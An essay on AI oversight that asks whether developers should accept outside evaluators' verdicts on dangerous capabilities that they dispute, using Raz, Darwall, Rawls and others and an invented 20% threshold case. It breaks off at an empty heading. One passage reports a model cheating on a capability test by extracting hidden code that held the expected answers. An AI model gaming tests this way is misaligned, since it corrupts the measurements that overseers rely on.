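# Why AI developers should, and do, accept oversight verdicts they dispute

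## What it means to accept a verdict without agreeing with it

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside testers from non-profit research groups, governments and consulting firms now test the systems too. Their conclusions matter partly because developers have promised to hold back a system that proves too capable, or to put extra safeguards around it.

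Developers sometimes doubt what outsiders conclude about their systems, and they can have decent grounds for it, since they have usually spent longer with those systems and can see parts of them that outsiders cannot. Suppose an outsider concludes that a system is too dangerous to release, and the developer believes in good faith that this is false. The developer might still have reason to accept the verdict because the outsider reached it fairly, or because the outsider has a record of being right. Whether developers should act on either reason is a philosophical question, separate from the empirical question of whether they do.

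### The terms

A developer is a company that builds the AI system being judged. An outside evaluator is a person or body, not part of the developer, that tests its systems or reviews its safety claims. A finding is an evaluator's conclusion about a fact or risk, such as "the model passes this threshold". A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer has promised, or has a duty, to act. A finding is a verdict when it is meant to settle what the developer must or should do next. For example, "the model completed 26 of 100 tasks" is only a finding in a research paper, but it is a verdict under a rule that ties release to the score.

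Accepting a verdict means acting on it and not working to defeat it, whether or not one believes it. Agreeing with it means believing that its factual content is true. A company that loses a lawsuit and pays the damages, while its lawyers still insist that the judge misread the contract, accepts the verdict without agreeing with it. A developer that releases a model despite privately believing the finding against it does the opposite. Motive does not matter here, so complying out of fear of a fine is still acceptance. A developer can also publish its objections, or appeal through a channel that the process provides, so long as it does what the verdict requires in the meantime. But quietly retesting until a better result turns up, or cutting off the evaluator's access, is working to defeat the verdict.

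Proposals for AI auditing already assume that a company can accept a verdict without agreeing with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies get the chance to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, and that auditors document the companies' objections. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending technical disputes to a separate panel of evaluators and keeping any unresolved disagreements visible in the record.

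The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of a state's legitimacy, and both can be applied to AI oversight. Perceived legitimacy, the sense that the sociologist Max Weber made standard, is the belief of those governed that a body has the right to have its verdicts followed. Normative legitimacy is that right itself. A body can have either without the other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. Those singled out included people at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and says it takes no money from those companies. Such suspicion lowers METR's perceived legitimacy whether or not METR deserves it, and however good its measurements are.

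A body's legitimacy can also come from its procedures or its outcomes. Procedural legitimacy depends on whether the body heard the developer, was impartial, gave reasons and allowed an appeal. Outcome legitimacy depends on how accurate its verdicts are, how much harm they prevent and how much they benefit those governed. AI evaluators are new and have had little time to build a record of outcomes. That record will also stay incomplete, because when a developer holds a model back, nobody finds out what the model would have done.

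Philosophers call a reason to follow a verdict content-independent if it depends on who gave the verdict and not on what the verdict says. In its account of the philosopher Joseph Raz, the encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who sets homework and expects her students to do it because she said so. Good evidence is a different sort of reason, and it stops persuading a developer who decides that the evidence is bad. Any reason to comply that remains after that must be content-independent.

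### Who judges AI systems at the end of 2026

There are few independent groups, and the same names recur. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outsiders to assess its safety work from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Commercial firms do similar work for clients. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a full-service evaluation practice that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up with the consulting firm Accenture.

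Governments have their own testers, the best known of which is the UK's AI Security Institute, a research directorate inside a government department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and it took 17 days for access to resume. The US federal process was itself voluntary when Curi described it that September.

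All of these bodies can, at most, test models and publish results, and even that depends on the developers. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and they sometimes hold contractual rights over what is published. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public assessment and the company's own assessment differ.

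Only a regulator or court with legal authority can compel a developer to comply. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission such powers over general-purpose AI models. American states are building a looser system around independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed or designated to check AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn that designation but doesn't require developers to use them, while an Illinois law requires large developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. Requiring an audit does not in itself require the developer to do what the auditor concludes.

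### An invented example: the 20% threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer must hold a model back if it succeeds on more than 20% of dangerous tasks. An outside evaluator runs 100 such tasks and the model succeeds on 26. The developer runs 100 and the model succeeds on 14. The results differ because the evaluator tried harder to get the model to succeed, with more careful prompts, better tools and more attempts at each task, not because either side cheated.

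A hundred tasks is a small sample, so each score is only an estimate of an underlying success rate. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* out of *n* trials, it runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The evaluator's interval is about 18–35% and the developer's about 9–22%. The 20% line falls inside both. On its own data, the evaluator cannot rule out that the true rate is below the threshold, and the developer cannot rule out that it is above. They could argue over the same 200 results for a year, both competently, and finish where they began.

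More data may not help much. Suppose each side ran 1,000 tasks and got the same percentages as before. The evaluator's interval would shrink to about 23–29% and the developer's to about 12–16%. Each side would then be confident in its result, and they would be further from agreement, because the evaluator measured what the model does under heavy coaxing and the developer measured what it does under light coaxing. Larger samples cannot show which of those the rule was about.

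### Four things a developer may dispute

A developer who accepts a verdict without agreeing with it may dispute the measurement, its interpretation, where the threshold lies, or what should happen once a model crosses it.

Measurements of what a model can do are less reliable than an outsider might expect. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that used a test to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, which seems right.

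*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send a system inputs and read its outputs gets results biased by the choice of inputs. An auditor who can also retrain the model or inspect its internal workings can find abilities that the first would miss. A developer who disputes a verdict can therefore object that the evaluator saw too little, though the evaluator can reply that the developer decided how much it saw.

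Interpretation is the step from a number to a claim about the world. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this step can be large. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. METR also had to interpret test scores when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol. It set aside its own three figures and relied on other scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-run trend in AI progress to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Someone could accept every number in that review and still reject the conclusion. In the invented case, the developer might accept the 26 but argue that no real attacker would coax a model so patiently.

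A developer might instead dispute the threshold. It might accept the 26% result and agree that it reflects a real danger, but say that the threshold should have been 30%. No experiment can show how much risk is too much. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, and Kalkar and colleagues likewise say that IVOs should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulatory intervention.

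How sure one has to be is part of the threshold, though it is easy to mistake for a statistical question. "Hold the model back if it succeeds on more than 20%" could mean holding it back unless the evidence makes a rate above 20% unlikely. In that case, even the developer's own estimate of 14% would not permit release, because its interval reaches 22%. The rule could also mean holding the model back only if the evidence makes a rate below 20% unlikely. Then even the evaluator's estimate of 26% would not stop the release, because its interval starts at 18%. Choosing between these readings depends on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, which neither side can learn by running more tasks.

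Finally, a developer may dispute the consequence. It might accept the number, its meaning and the line, but argue that releasing the model to vetted customers, or with closer monitoring, is more sensible than withholding it altogether.

Only the disputes over measurement and interpretation are disputes of fact, which have a right answer even if nobody can find it in time. Where the line should lie and what should happen beyond it are questions of value and policy, and skill at testing models gives an evaluator no special standing on them. The distinction is easy to lose in practice because "your test is flawed" sounds more respectable coming from a company than "we would like to run more risk than that". An evaluator that has often measured well has therefore earned some deference on the 26 disputes of fact, but very little on the 20 about value and policy.

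### Waiting for agreement, and obeying regardless

A rule that nobody has to act until both sides agree would hand the decision to whichever side prefers the status quo, because the model must be either on or off the market while they argue. If it stays on sale, the developer earns money for every week the dispute lasts, which gives it a reason to find one more objection. The objection may even be sincere, since people are good at finding fault with results that cost them money. If the model stays off the market, an evaluator with a weak test can block it simply by never conceding.

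Delay is also especially useful to AI developers, because models change so fast. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should attach to a specific version of a system, and that an updated version needs a fresh review. This is sensible as science, but it lets a developer avoid ever acting on a verdict by prolonging the dispute until the next version is ready. The finding of 26 out of 100 would then apply only to a model that is no longer sold.

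The opposite rule, accepting whatever the oversight body says, fails for other reasons. Evaluators make mistakes, and automatic obedience would force developers to act on every one. If a law had bound OpenAI to the first figure from METR's test, the outcome would have depended on a choice about how to count cheating. Automatic obedience also protects the public less than it appears to. Evaluators today mostly get their work because a developer invites or pays them, and a company that picks its own judge gives up little by promising to obey. A body can also overstep its authority, since being competent to report a success rate does not give it the right to order the developer to delete the model.

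Ignoring verdicts is no better. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations from inside the companies "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions. A workable system needs a reason to comply that applies even when the developer believes the verdict is wrong, but not if the oversight body is corrupt, exceeds its remit or relies on a test that does not work. The last exception is awkward because a developer that has just lost can nearly always persuade itself that the test did not work, so someone else has to judge whether it did.

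## Philosophical reasons to obey a ruling one thinks mistaken

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave an early argument for obeying a judge who may be wrong, using arithmetic as his example. Sums have right answers, but even practised people get them wrong, and a sum does not become correct because many people approve it. When two people disagree over an account, Hobbes wrote, they must agree to accept as right the reasoning of an arbitrator "to whose sentence they will both stand". His reason was that they would otherwise come to blows or never settle the matter, and he did not claim that the arbitrator adds better than they do.

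Hobbes criticised people who call for right reason to decide a dispute but mean their own reason. He compared them to a card player who, after the trump suit has been turned up, treats as trumps whichever suit he holds most of. A developer does much the same if it dismisses an unfavourable verdict as somebody's opinion when it would have cited a favourable one as proof of safety.

John Locke worried more about bias. In his 1690 treatise *Of Civil Government*, he wrote that people without a government lack, among other things, "a known and indifferent [impartial] judge" with authority to settle disputes under an established law. They need one because "self-love will make men partial to themselves and their friends" (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Essential Locke*, 2022). He applied the point to rulers too, asking how absolute monarchy could be a remedy when the monarch is only a man and remains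 judge in his own case (reprinted in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Founding Documents*). One could likewise ask whether an AI evaluator is impartial if it hopes the developer will hire it again.

Hobbes and Locke give stronger reasons for having a judge than for obeying a ruling that seems mistaken. They also assume that both sides want the dispute to end, but a developer whose model is already on sale can be content to leave a dispute unsettled.

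### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a fuller answer in "Authority and Justification" (1985) and *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, two people refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision. The arbitrator's job is to weigh the reasons that already apply to them. They should then do what the arbitrator decided because the arbitrator decided it, and not act on the reasons already weighed. Either may still think, and say, that the arbitrator weighed those reasons badly, but may not act on that belief. The example is therefore a good model of accepting a ruling without agreeing with it.

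Raz's account rests on three theses, which Hershovitz (2003) sets out and then criticises in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on the matter at hand. An evaluator that ruled against a model to help a rival company would violate this thesis, since a rival's profits give the developer no reason to hold the model back.

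According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably conform better to the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons alone. For example, a patient who knows no medicine should take the drug the doctor orders, because he is more likely to get the right drug that way.

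According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces some of the reasons a person already had, rather than simply being weighed alongside them. Hershovitz explains this by comparing orders with requests. Someone who asks for help with the groceries expects the other person to weigh the request against their other plans. A mother who orders her son to wash the dishes doesn't intend him to weigh the order against a game of tennis. Her order is also content-independent, because she could have ordered the opposite and still have given him a reason, though Hershovitz adds that an order to do something very harmful may give no reason.

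Without pre-emption, some reasons would count twice. Suppose the evaluator in the 20% case considers both the developer's result of 14% and its own result of 26%, and rules that the model exceeds the threshold. If the developer then weighs the ruling against its 14%, it counts that result a second time, because the evaluator already considered it in reaching the ruling.

On this account, someone who obeys an authority only when they agree with it gains nothing from it, so the cases that matter are those in which it seems wrong. Suppose an evaluator is right about 90% of models and a developer about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 models, they will disagree about 26, and the evaluator will be right about 18 of those. The developer does better to obey in all 26 cases, even though its own view will be correct in about eight.

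Philosophers still dispute whether people can, or should, exclude their own reasons completely. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* cites Daniel Whiting, who argues that people cannot choose which reasons they act for, and Noam Gur, who thinks it unreasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. Quigley, in *Against Deference to Authority*, points out that because laws are general, even the best states sometimes give bad orders, some of which non-experts can recognize. If obedience is justified by its results, Quigley argues, an automatic habit of obeying that people can break when necessary will probably produce better results than complete deference. That sounds right for a citizen with little at stake in any one law, but a developer may earn a great deal each time it breaks the habit, which makes it a bad judge of when to do so.

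### When the developer knows more than the evaluator

Raz's argument works only if the authority does better than the subject would alone. If the accuracy figures were swapped, so that the developer was right 90% of the time and the evaluator 80%, the developer would be right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, and under the normal justification thesis it should ignore the evaluator. This is a serious problem for AI oversight, since the developer usually knows its own model better. Quigley notes that Raz exempts subjects from authority in fields where they are the experts.

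The person who knows more is not always the better judge, though. Hershovitz imagines a doctor, Dave, who is ill and knows slightly more about his illness than his colleague Eboo does. Eboo may still be the better judge of Dave's treatment, because Dave is too involved to think clearly about it. If so, Eboo has authority over Dave on Raz's own test.

The same can happen with the 20% threshold. Suppose the rule is about what a patient attacker could get the model to do, and such an attacker would succeed 25% of the time. The developer knows its model well, so its estimates vary little, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. But it has little wish to see the model succeed at dangerous tasks, so it coaxes lightly and its estimates are 8 points too low on average. The evaluator's estimates are only 1 point too low on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If both sets of errors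 follow a normal distribution, the evaluator will correctly put the model over the threshold about 84% of the time, despite knowing it less well, and the developer only about 7% of the time.

But if the developer's estimates were only 2 points too low, it would be right about 93% of the time, more often than the evaluator. So on Raz's account, a scrupulous developer could owe an evaluator less obedience than a careless one does, even when both face the same ruling. This is a problem for a regulator, because it would have to find out how biased each company is before knowing which ones its rulings bind, and every company would claim to be scrupulous.

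According to McBride's (2011) reconstruction of Raz's view in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, people subject to an authority must be able to know that it knows better than they do. Placani criticises Raz's theory on the basis of this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is awkward for a developer, because a biased party is badly placed to measure its own bias. However, the developer could look at its record. If users have regularly got its earlier models to do things that its own tests had missed, it has evidence of bias that does not depend on who is right about the present model.

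Coordination is another reason for a developer to obey, even when it knows more than the evaluator. Raz's standard example is which side of the road to drive on. The legislator who picks a side needs no special knowledge of roads, because drivers mainly need everyone to use the same one. AI developers similarly need a common way of testing. The 20% rule means little if one company spends an hour coaxing its model and another spends a month. An evaluator can set the amount of coaxing for all of them, even if each would have chosen differently.

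A developer can gain a lot by releasing a model while its rivals hold theirs back, unlike a driver, who gains nothing by being the only one on the wrong side of the road. Making an evaluator's ruling public therefore doesn't by itself remove the incentive to release. Each developer also needs some assurance that the others will obey, and it has less reason to hold back if they clearly won't.

Developers also have reason to obey because other people would suffer if a dangerous model got out. A developer that releases a model because it trusts its own 14% is deciding how much danger those people will live with, and it collects the revenue while they bear the risk. It owes them care, and arguably it also owes them a decision by someone else, even if its own measurements are better. Keeping a safe model off the market harms the people it would have helped, but that does not give the developer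 the right to decide because it knows more. Raz can count duties to third parties among the developer's reasons, but under his test they support obedience only if obeying makes the developer likelier to fulfil them. The test therefore does not explain why the developer should not be the judge.

### Rulings that settle what to do but not what to believe

Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, distinguishes epistemic authority from what he calls decisionist authority. People follow epistemic authorities, such as doctors, for their knowledge. A decisionist authority is like an umpire, whose decision matters because somebody has to make one. Much of the trouble with Raz's test comes from treating an evaluator only as an epistemic authority.

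The political philosopher Gerald Gaus built his theory of government around an umpire. In *Justificatory liberalism* (1996), he followed Hobbes, Locke and Kant in arguing that citizens have conclusive reason to appoint an umpire for disputes in which public justification is inconclusive. An umpire's call settles what the players do next. A batter who is given out leaves the field, but he can still believe the call was wrong.

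The 20% case fits Gaus's condition that the arguments be inconclusive, since neither side could refute the other with 100 tasks each. But the condition also limits the umpire's authority. If the evaluator had tested the wrong model, the case against the verdict would be conclusive, and the developer could decline to follow it without claiming a right to overrule umpires.

In his essay "Authority" (2002), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro contrasted Raz's view, which he called the mediation model, with an arbitration model. On the mediation model, an authority stands between people and their reasons and helps them act on those reasons. On the arbitration model, a ruling binds the parties because they have committed themselves to a process for settling disputes, whether or not the ruling improves their conduct. Shapiro thought democratic authority works this way. A fair procedure shares power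 among people who disagree, and whoever disobeys because they lost takes more than their share by imposing their view on everyone else. A working paper, *The Arbitration Conception of Authority, Law as Integrity and Normative Positivism*, likewise argues that an arbitrator model describes the demands of legal authority better than Raz's account does.

This removes the problem of the knowledgeable developer, since the reason to obey does not depend on what the developer knows. But it creates another problem, because a company must have some reason to be in the process at all. Two neighbours who hire an arbitrator have obviously joined a process, but a developer that let an evaluator test its model out of curiosity has not.

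Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) offers a reason that does not depend on anyone having agreed to obey. In what Waldron calls the circumstances of politics, members of a group feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. He thinks opponents of a law made fairly in those circumstances ought "not to immediately disparage it, or think of ways of nullifying it" (quoted in Hershovitz). They may campaign to repeal it, but until they succeed it remains the community's decision and deserves respect for how it was made, whatever its merits.

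A developer that publishes its objections to a verdict is acting much like someone who campaigns against a law, while quietly retesting until it gets a better number is much like nullifying the law. But Waldron was writing about legislatures, and METR and Apollo Research have no electorate, so his argument gives their verdicts no standing of their own. It could support the verdict of a body that a legislature has empowered to decide, but only within the limits of that power.

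Raz's main reply to Waldron is that Waldron's argument undermines itself. People also disagree about what follows from disagreement, so a theory that starts from disagreement never reaches a claim that is beyond dispute. The reply has some force against Waldron as a philosopher but is not much use to a company, because someone must decide whether to release a model even if firms still disagree about the theory of authority.

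### Darwall on the right to command

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, objected that Raz had shown why it can be sensible to obey someone, but not why that person has a right to be obeyed. In an example McBride quotes, Darwall imagines having good reason to save for retirement and knowing that he would save best by doing whatever a financial expert told him. If he ignored her, he might end up poor, but he would not wrong her, because she would have no right to his obedience.

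Darwall (2007) argues in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* that authority always involves the standing to make demands and hold others to account. If someone is standing on your foot, you might get him to move by making him see that you are in pain, which would give anyone a reason to help. Or you might demand that he move because it is your foot. He can accept the second reason only by accepting that you have the standing to make the demand and to hold him to account if he refuses. According to Darwall, facts about how well things would turn out cannot create this standing. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) calls such facts "reasons of the wrong kind".

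McBride reports that Raz agreed the financial expert has no authority but denied that she passes his test. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, he should believe her, since she is the expert. He then knows as much as she does about the choice, so her instruction adds nothing. An instruction adds something when giving it changes the situation, as when it coordinates people or fixes a boundary that was vague.

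Applied to AI, that concession matters more than it seems to. An evaluator with only expertise to offer could just publish its results, because an order would give the developer no further reason to act. Raz would also be telling the developer to change its mind, and it would then agree with the verdict. The developer in question has considered the evidence and still disagrees. A ruling gives it more reason to act where the rule is vague. The threshold "succeeds on more than 20% of dangerous tasks" did not specify how hard testers should try to coax the model into succeeding, so someone had to decide. A body with that job can settle the question for everyone, much as a legislator settles which side of the road to drive on.

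The people at risk have something like the standing of Darwall's foot owner, because the danger falls on them. Few of them can make the demand in person, and Darwall notes that under the rule of law even the victims of an injury must make their claims through the courts. A public regulator can make the demand on their behalf, but a private evaluator, however good its tests are, can do so only if a law or the developer's own promise gives it that role.

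Darwall also holds that authority must be justifiable to those it binds in a way that respects their equal standing. This requirement is met if the developer can reasonably be expected to accept the authority, even if it does not, so the developer has no veto. But the requirement does count against a body that declines to explain its verdicts.

### Hershovitz on procedure

Raz's test also leaves out how an authority reaches its decisions, and Hershovitz argues that for governments this matters in its own right. People don't care how a guitar teacher learned to teach as long as the pupils improve, but they do object when a government makes decisions behind closed doors, even good ones. They want a say because the decisions shape their lives, because they are one another's equals, and because there are no obvious experts on what a society should value. Hershovitz concludes that making decisions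 together "can be more important than getting them right".

One could reply that Raz's test can include all this. If people have reason to follow fair procedures, they conform better to their reasons by obeying whatever a fair procedure produces. Hershovitz answers that the test would then be empty, because it would be compatible with every correct theory of legitimacy. Raz conceded part of the point, writing that the value of participation may justify "some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". Hershovitz would accept more shortfall than Raz, but not an unlimited amount, because a fair procedure that kept producing disasters would destroy the values it was meant to serve. David Estlund and other theorists of fair procedure have examined how much accuracy one should trade for fairness.

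An AI evaluator is like the guitar teacher when the dispute is about whether the model completed 26 tasks, but Hershovitz's concerns about who had a say apply in full to disputes about where the threshold should be set.

In a later essay, *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz argues that being able to perform a role does not by itself give anyone authority. One has to justify the whole practice around the role, as one would for teachers or parents. For AI evaluation, that means considering who appoints evaluators, who pays them and what happens to their findings, as well as the quality of one lab's tests.

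### What a promise adds, and when it lapses

A promise can give an evaluator the standing to demand compliance that Darwall found missing in Raz. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* gives the example of someone who receives ten guns and promises ten pounds of butter in return. The other party can now demand the butter. Likewise, a developer that promises to abide by an evaluator's verdict gives the evaluator a right to complain if the developer breaks that promise. The promise still holds when the developer thinks the verdict is mistaken. Everyone knows that judges err, and a developer that promised to obey only correct rulings would still be following its own judgment about which rulings were correct.

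A promise binds a developer that disputes a ruling only if it is a promise to accept the evaluator's verdict, such as "We will hold the model back if the evaluator finds that it succeeds on more than 20% of dangerous tasks." If the promise leaves out the evaluator and says only "if the model succeeds on more than 20%," a developer that sincerely believes its own figure of 14% can release the model and think that it has kept its word.

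It also matters who received the promise. The recipient can usually release the other party from it, so if the developer promised only the evaluator, the two could privately agree to drop the matter and leave the public with no grounds for complaint. A published policy that a company may rewrite whenever it likes is weaker still, because nobody in particular can hold the company to the old wording.

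Hershovitz thinks consent does little to legitimise governments. Few people have really consented to theirs, and consent to a wicked authority is no more binding than a promise to do something atrocious. He cites Raz's view that consent to a political authority works only if the authority passes some independent test. Consent counts for more between a company and an evaluator, since a developer with lawyers can read the terms and decline. But Raz's condition still matters, because the developer may have chosen an evaluator it expected to be lenient.

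Commercial arbitration shows in detail when such a promise lapses, because American courts must often decide whether to enforce an award that the losing party calls wrong. They generally do not overturn an award just for being wrong. New York Appellate Digest quotes a ruling that courts cannot review an arbitrator's decision even where the arbitrator "has made an error of law or fact", with narrow exceptions for awards that are irrational, violate a strong public policy or clearly exceed a stated limit on the arbitrator's power. JD Supra's *Vacating an Arbitration Award* lists New Jersey's grounds, which include corruption, fraud, evident partiality and a refusal to consider material evidence.

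Fraud does not invalidate every arbitration award. The law firm Simpson Thacher describes a test under which the losing party must prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence, show that due diligence would not have uncovered it in time, and show that it materially relates to an issue in the arbitration. The court that applied the test upheld the award because the alleged perjury did not bear on any such issue. By the same principle, invented test results would invalidate an evaluator's verdict, but a false statement about its office lease would not. A developer also could not rely on a favourable verdict if it had secretly given the evaluator a weaker version of the model.

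Bias is more serious because it can undermine even a correct verdict. In a New York case published on FindLaw, an arbitrator's conviction had established corruption. The court held that the corruption tainted the process, and it quoted an earlier decision's reasoning that courts must guard "the integrity of the process, as opposed to the correctness of the individual decision" precisely because they defer to awards. A losing party that cannot appeal on the merits has little protection beyond an honest process.

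If an evaluator exceeds its mandate, for example by ordering the developer to delete the model, the developer can ignore the order but still has a duty to obey the finding.

Gross error is the hardest case, and lawyers have not always treated it the same way. *The Arbitrator Blew It! Now What?* (2003) opens with a self-described friend of arbitration who wrote in 1792 that courts must set aside any award containing a "plain mistake of law or fact". It contrasts his view with Vermont's strong tradition of upholding awards, which nearly every American jurisdiction shares. Upholding awards leaves more mistakes in place, but it also stops the loser from reopening the whole dispute by claiming that a mistake was plain.

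Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. In a long addition, the total may be out by thousands, yet no one can tell without redoing the whole sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only by a little. Raz thought that a clear mistake might stop a directive from being binding. If great mistakes did so too, people would have to redo the arbitrator's reasoning every time to check for them, and there would be no point in having an arbitrator.

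An evaluator makes a clear mistake if it tests last year's model, or writes 36 where its own records show 26. The complaint that it coaxed the model too hard does not allege a clear mistake. The complaint may be right, and the evaluator may even be badly wrong, but nobody can establish this without reopening the dispute that the parties asked the evaluator to settle.

### Companies as the ones who obey

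Nearly all of these arguments are about people, and companies differ from people in ways that strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others. Locke's worry that self-love makes people partial to themselves applies more strongly to a company, which has investors to satisfy and managers who may lose their jobs or bonuses if a release slips. A company can also hire experts to find fault with the verdict, and each may be honest about the flaw they were asked to look for.

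Companies also have less to lose by obeying than people do. Raz accepted that people should decide some matters for themselves even if an authority would decide better, and Hershovitz gives choosing a career or friends as examples. Deciding when to release a software product is not such a matter, because a company has no life of its own to lead, though it may lose money or make a worse decision by deferring to an evaluator.

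For the same reason, a company cannot claim all the procedural rights that Hershovitz defends. He bases them on autonomy, dignity and the harm of feeling voiceless, which belong to citizens. The developer's claim to a hearing has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that it knows things the evaluator does not and that the verdict affects the people who work for it and own it. Citizens still have their own claims, so if they have set up a fair public process for deciding how much risk to run, a company that evades the result overrides their say.

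Darwall's account requires more of the one who obeys. He argues that to hold someone responsible, one must suppose that they can recognise the demand as legitimate and hold themselves to it. A company cannot feel guilt, but it can receive a demand, consider it at a board meeting, answer with reasons and change what it does, and courts already hold companies to contracts on that basis. Those abilities seem to be enough for the duty to accept a verdict, even if blaming a company is stranger than blaming a person.

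Of these reasons, promises apply most easily to companies. Hershovitz observes that groups, including corporations, can make decisions that bind their members. A company's promise can therefore remain binding after the people who made it leave, and a new chief executive who thinks the evaluator incompetent cannot escape it on the ground that her predecessor signed it.

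## Philosophical arguments about fair procedures and correct results

A promise to accept an evaluator's verdicts can bind a developer, but it does not show that the evaluator deserved the promise. Some philosophers would judge the evaluator by how it reaches its verdicts, and others by how often the verdicts are right.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by their relation to the right result. In perfect procedural justice, there is a right result and a procedure that is certain to produce it. For example, two people can divide a cake equally if one cuts and the other chooses first. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a right result but no procedure that is certain to produce it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial, where the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the offence but can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. In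 pure procedural justice, there is no right result apart from the procedure. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, any final division of the money is fair.

Testing an AI system is like holding a trial. For any stated amount of effort to draw out its abilities, the model has a true success rate at dangerous tasks, which is either above 20% or not. No test is certain to show which, since the sampled tasks may be unrepresentative by chance or unlike what an attacker would try. Rawls notes that a miscarriage of justice can happen without anyone being at fault, and an evaluator can likewise reach a false verdict without having done anything wrong.

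Deciding how much coaxing the rule requires is closer to the gambling case, because a fair process could reasonably lead to any of several amounts, though not to one minute, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Rawls adds that the result of a pure procedure is fair only if people actually carried it out. So a developer cannot defend its own light coaxing by saying that a fair process might have led to the same amount.

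### Pure proceduralism and the coin toss

Pure proceduralists extend the gambling case to all decisions. They hold that a decision binds people because a fair procedure produced it, regardless of the decision's quality. This view is attractive for AI oversight because a developer and an evaluator who disagree about a model might still agree that the hearing was fair.

The political philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, objects that tossing a coin is fair too. It gives everyone equal influence over the result, because nobody has any, and it is much cheaper than an election. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a coin toss could justify a law as well as a vote does. Estlund concludes that people expect democracy not only to be fair but also to draw on opinions that are at least somewhat intelligent.

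A proceduralist could reply that a fair procedure includes a hearing, which a coin toss lacks, but a hearing can be added. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund imagines letting everyone argue first and then tossing a coin among the options that still have supporters. An AI evaluator could similarly read the developer's objections, publish a careful summary, and toss a coin between "above the threshold" and "below it". The developer would have been heard but would still have no good reason to act on the verdict. Defenders of voting can also say that a vote, unlike a coin, tends to pick what most people think best, but this does not help an evaluator, because a model's success rate does not depend on what most people think.

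### Correctness theories and the unresolved dispute

Under a correctness theory, a decision binds people only if it is right. Estlund attributes this view to Rousseau, who held that a citizen on the losing side of a properly conducted vote should conclude that he was wrong about what the community really wills.

Nobody can apply the standard while the dispute lasts. The developer believes that its model is below the threshold, so telling it that only correct verdicts bind gives it no reason to obey this one. A good evaluator does little to solve this problem. If an evaluator is right about 90 models in 100, the other ten verdicts aren't binding under the theory, and since nobody knows which ten, every developer can suppose that its own case is among them.

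A correctness theorist might answer that the developer should change its mind, because an evaluator with that record is probably right. Estlund doubts that this works for moral questions. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and 999 of the statements are true. Someone draws a card with the statement that assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. He thinks this person could accept that the statement is almost certainly true and still not be ready to agree with it. He admits that the case is puzzling, and he does not make the same claim about factual questions. It would normally be irresponsible to dismiss a trained physicist's view of simultaneity just because it seems wrong.

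So an evaluator's good record counts for more in a dispute over the measurement than in one over where the threshold should lie.

### Estlund's jury

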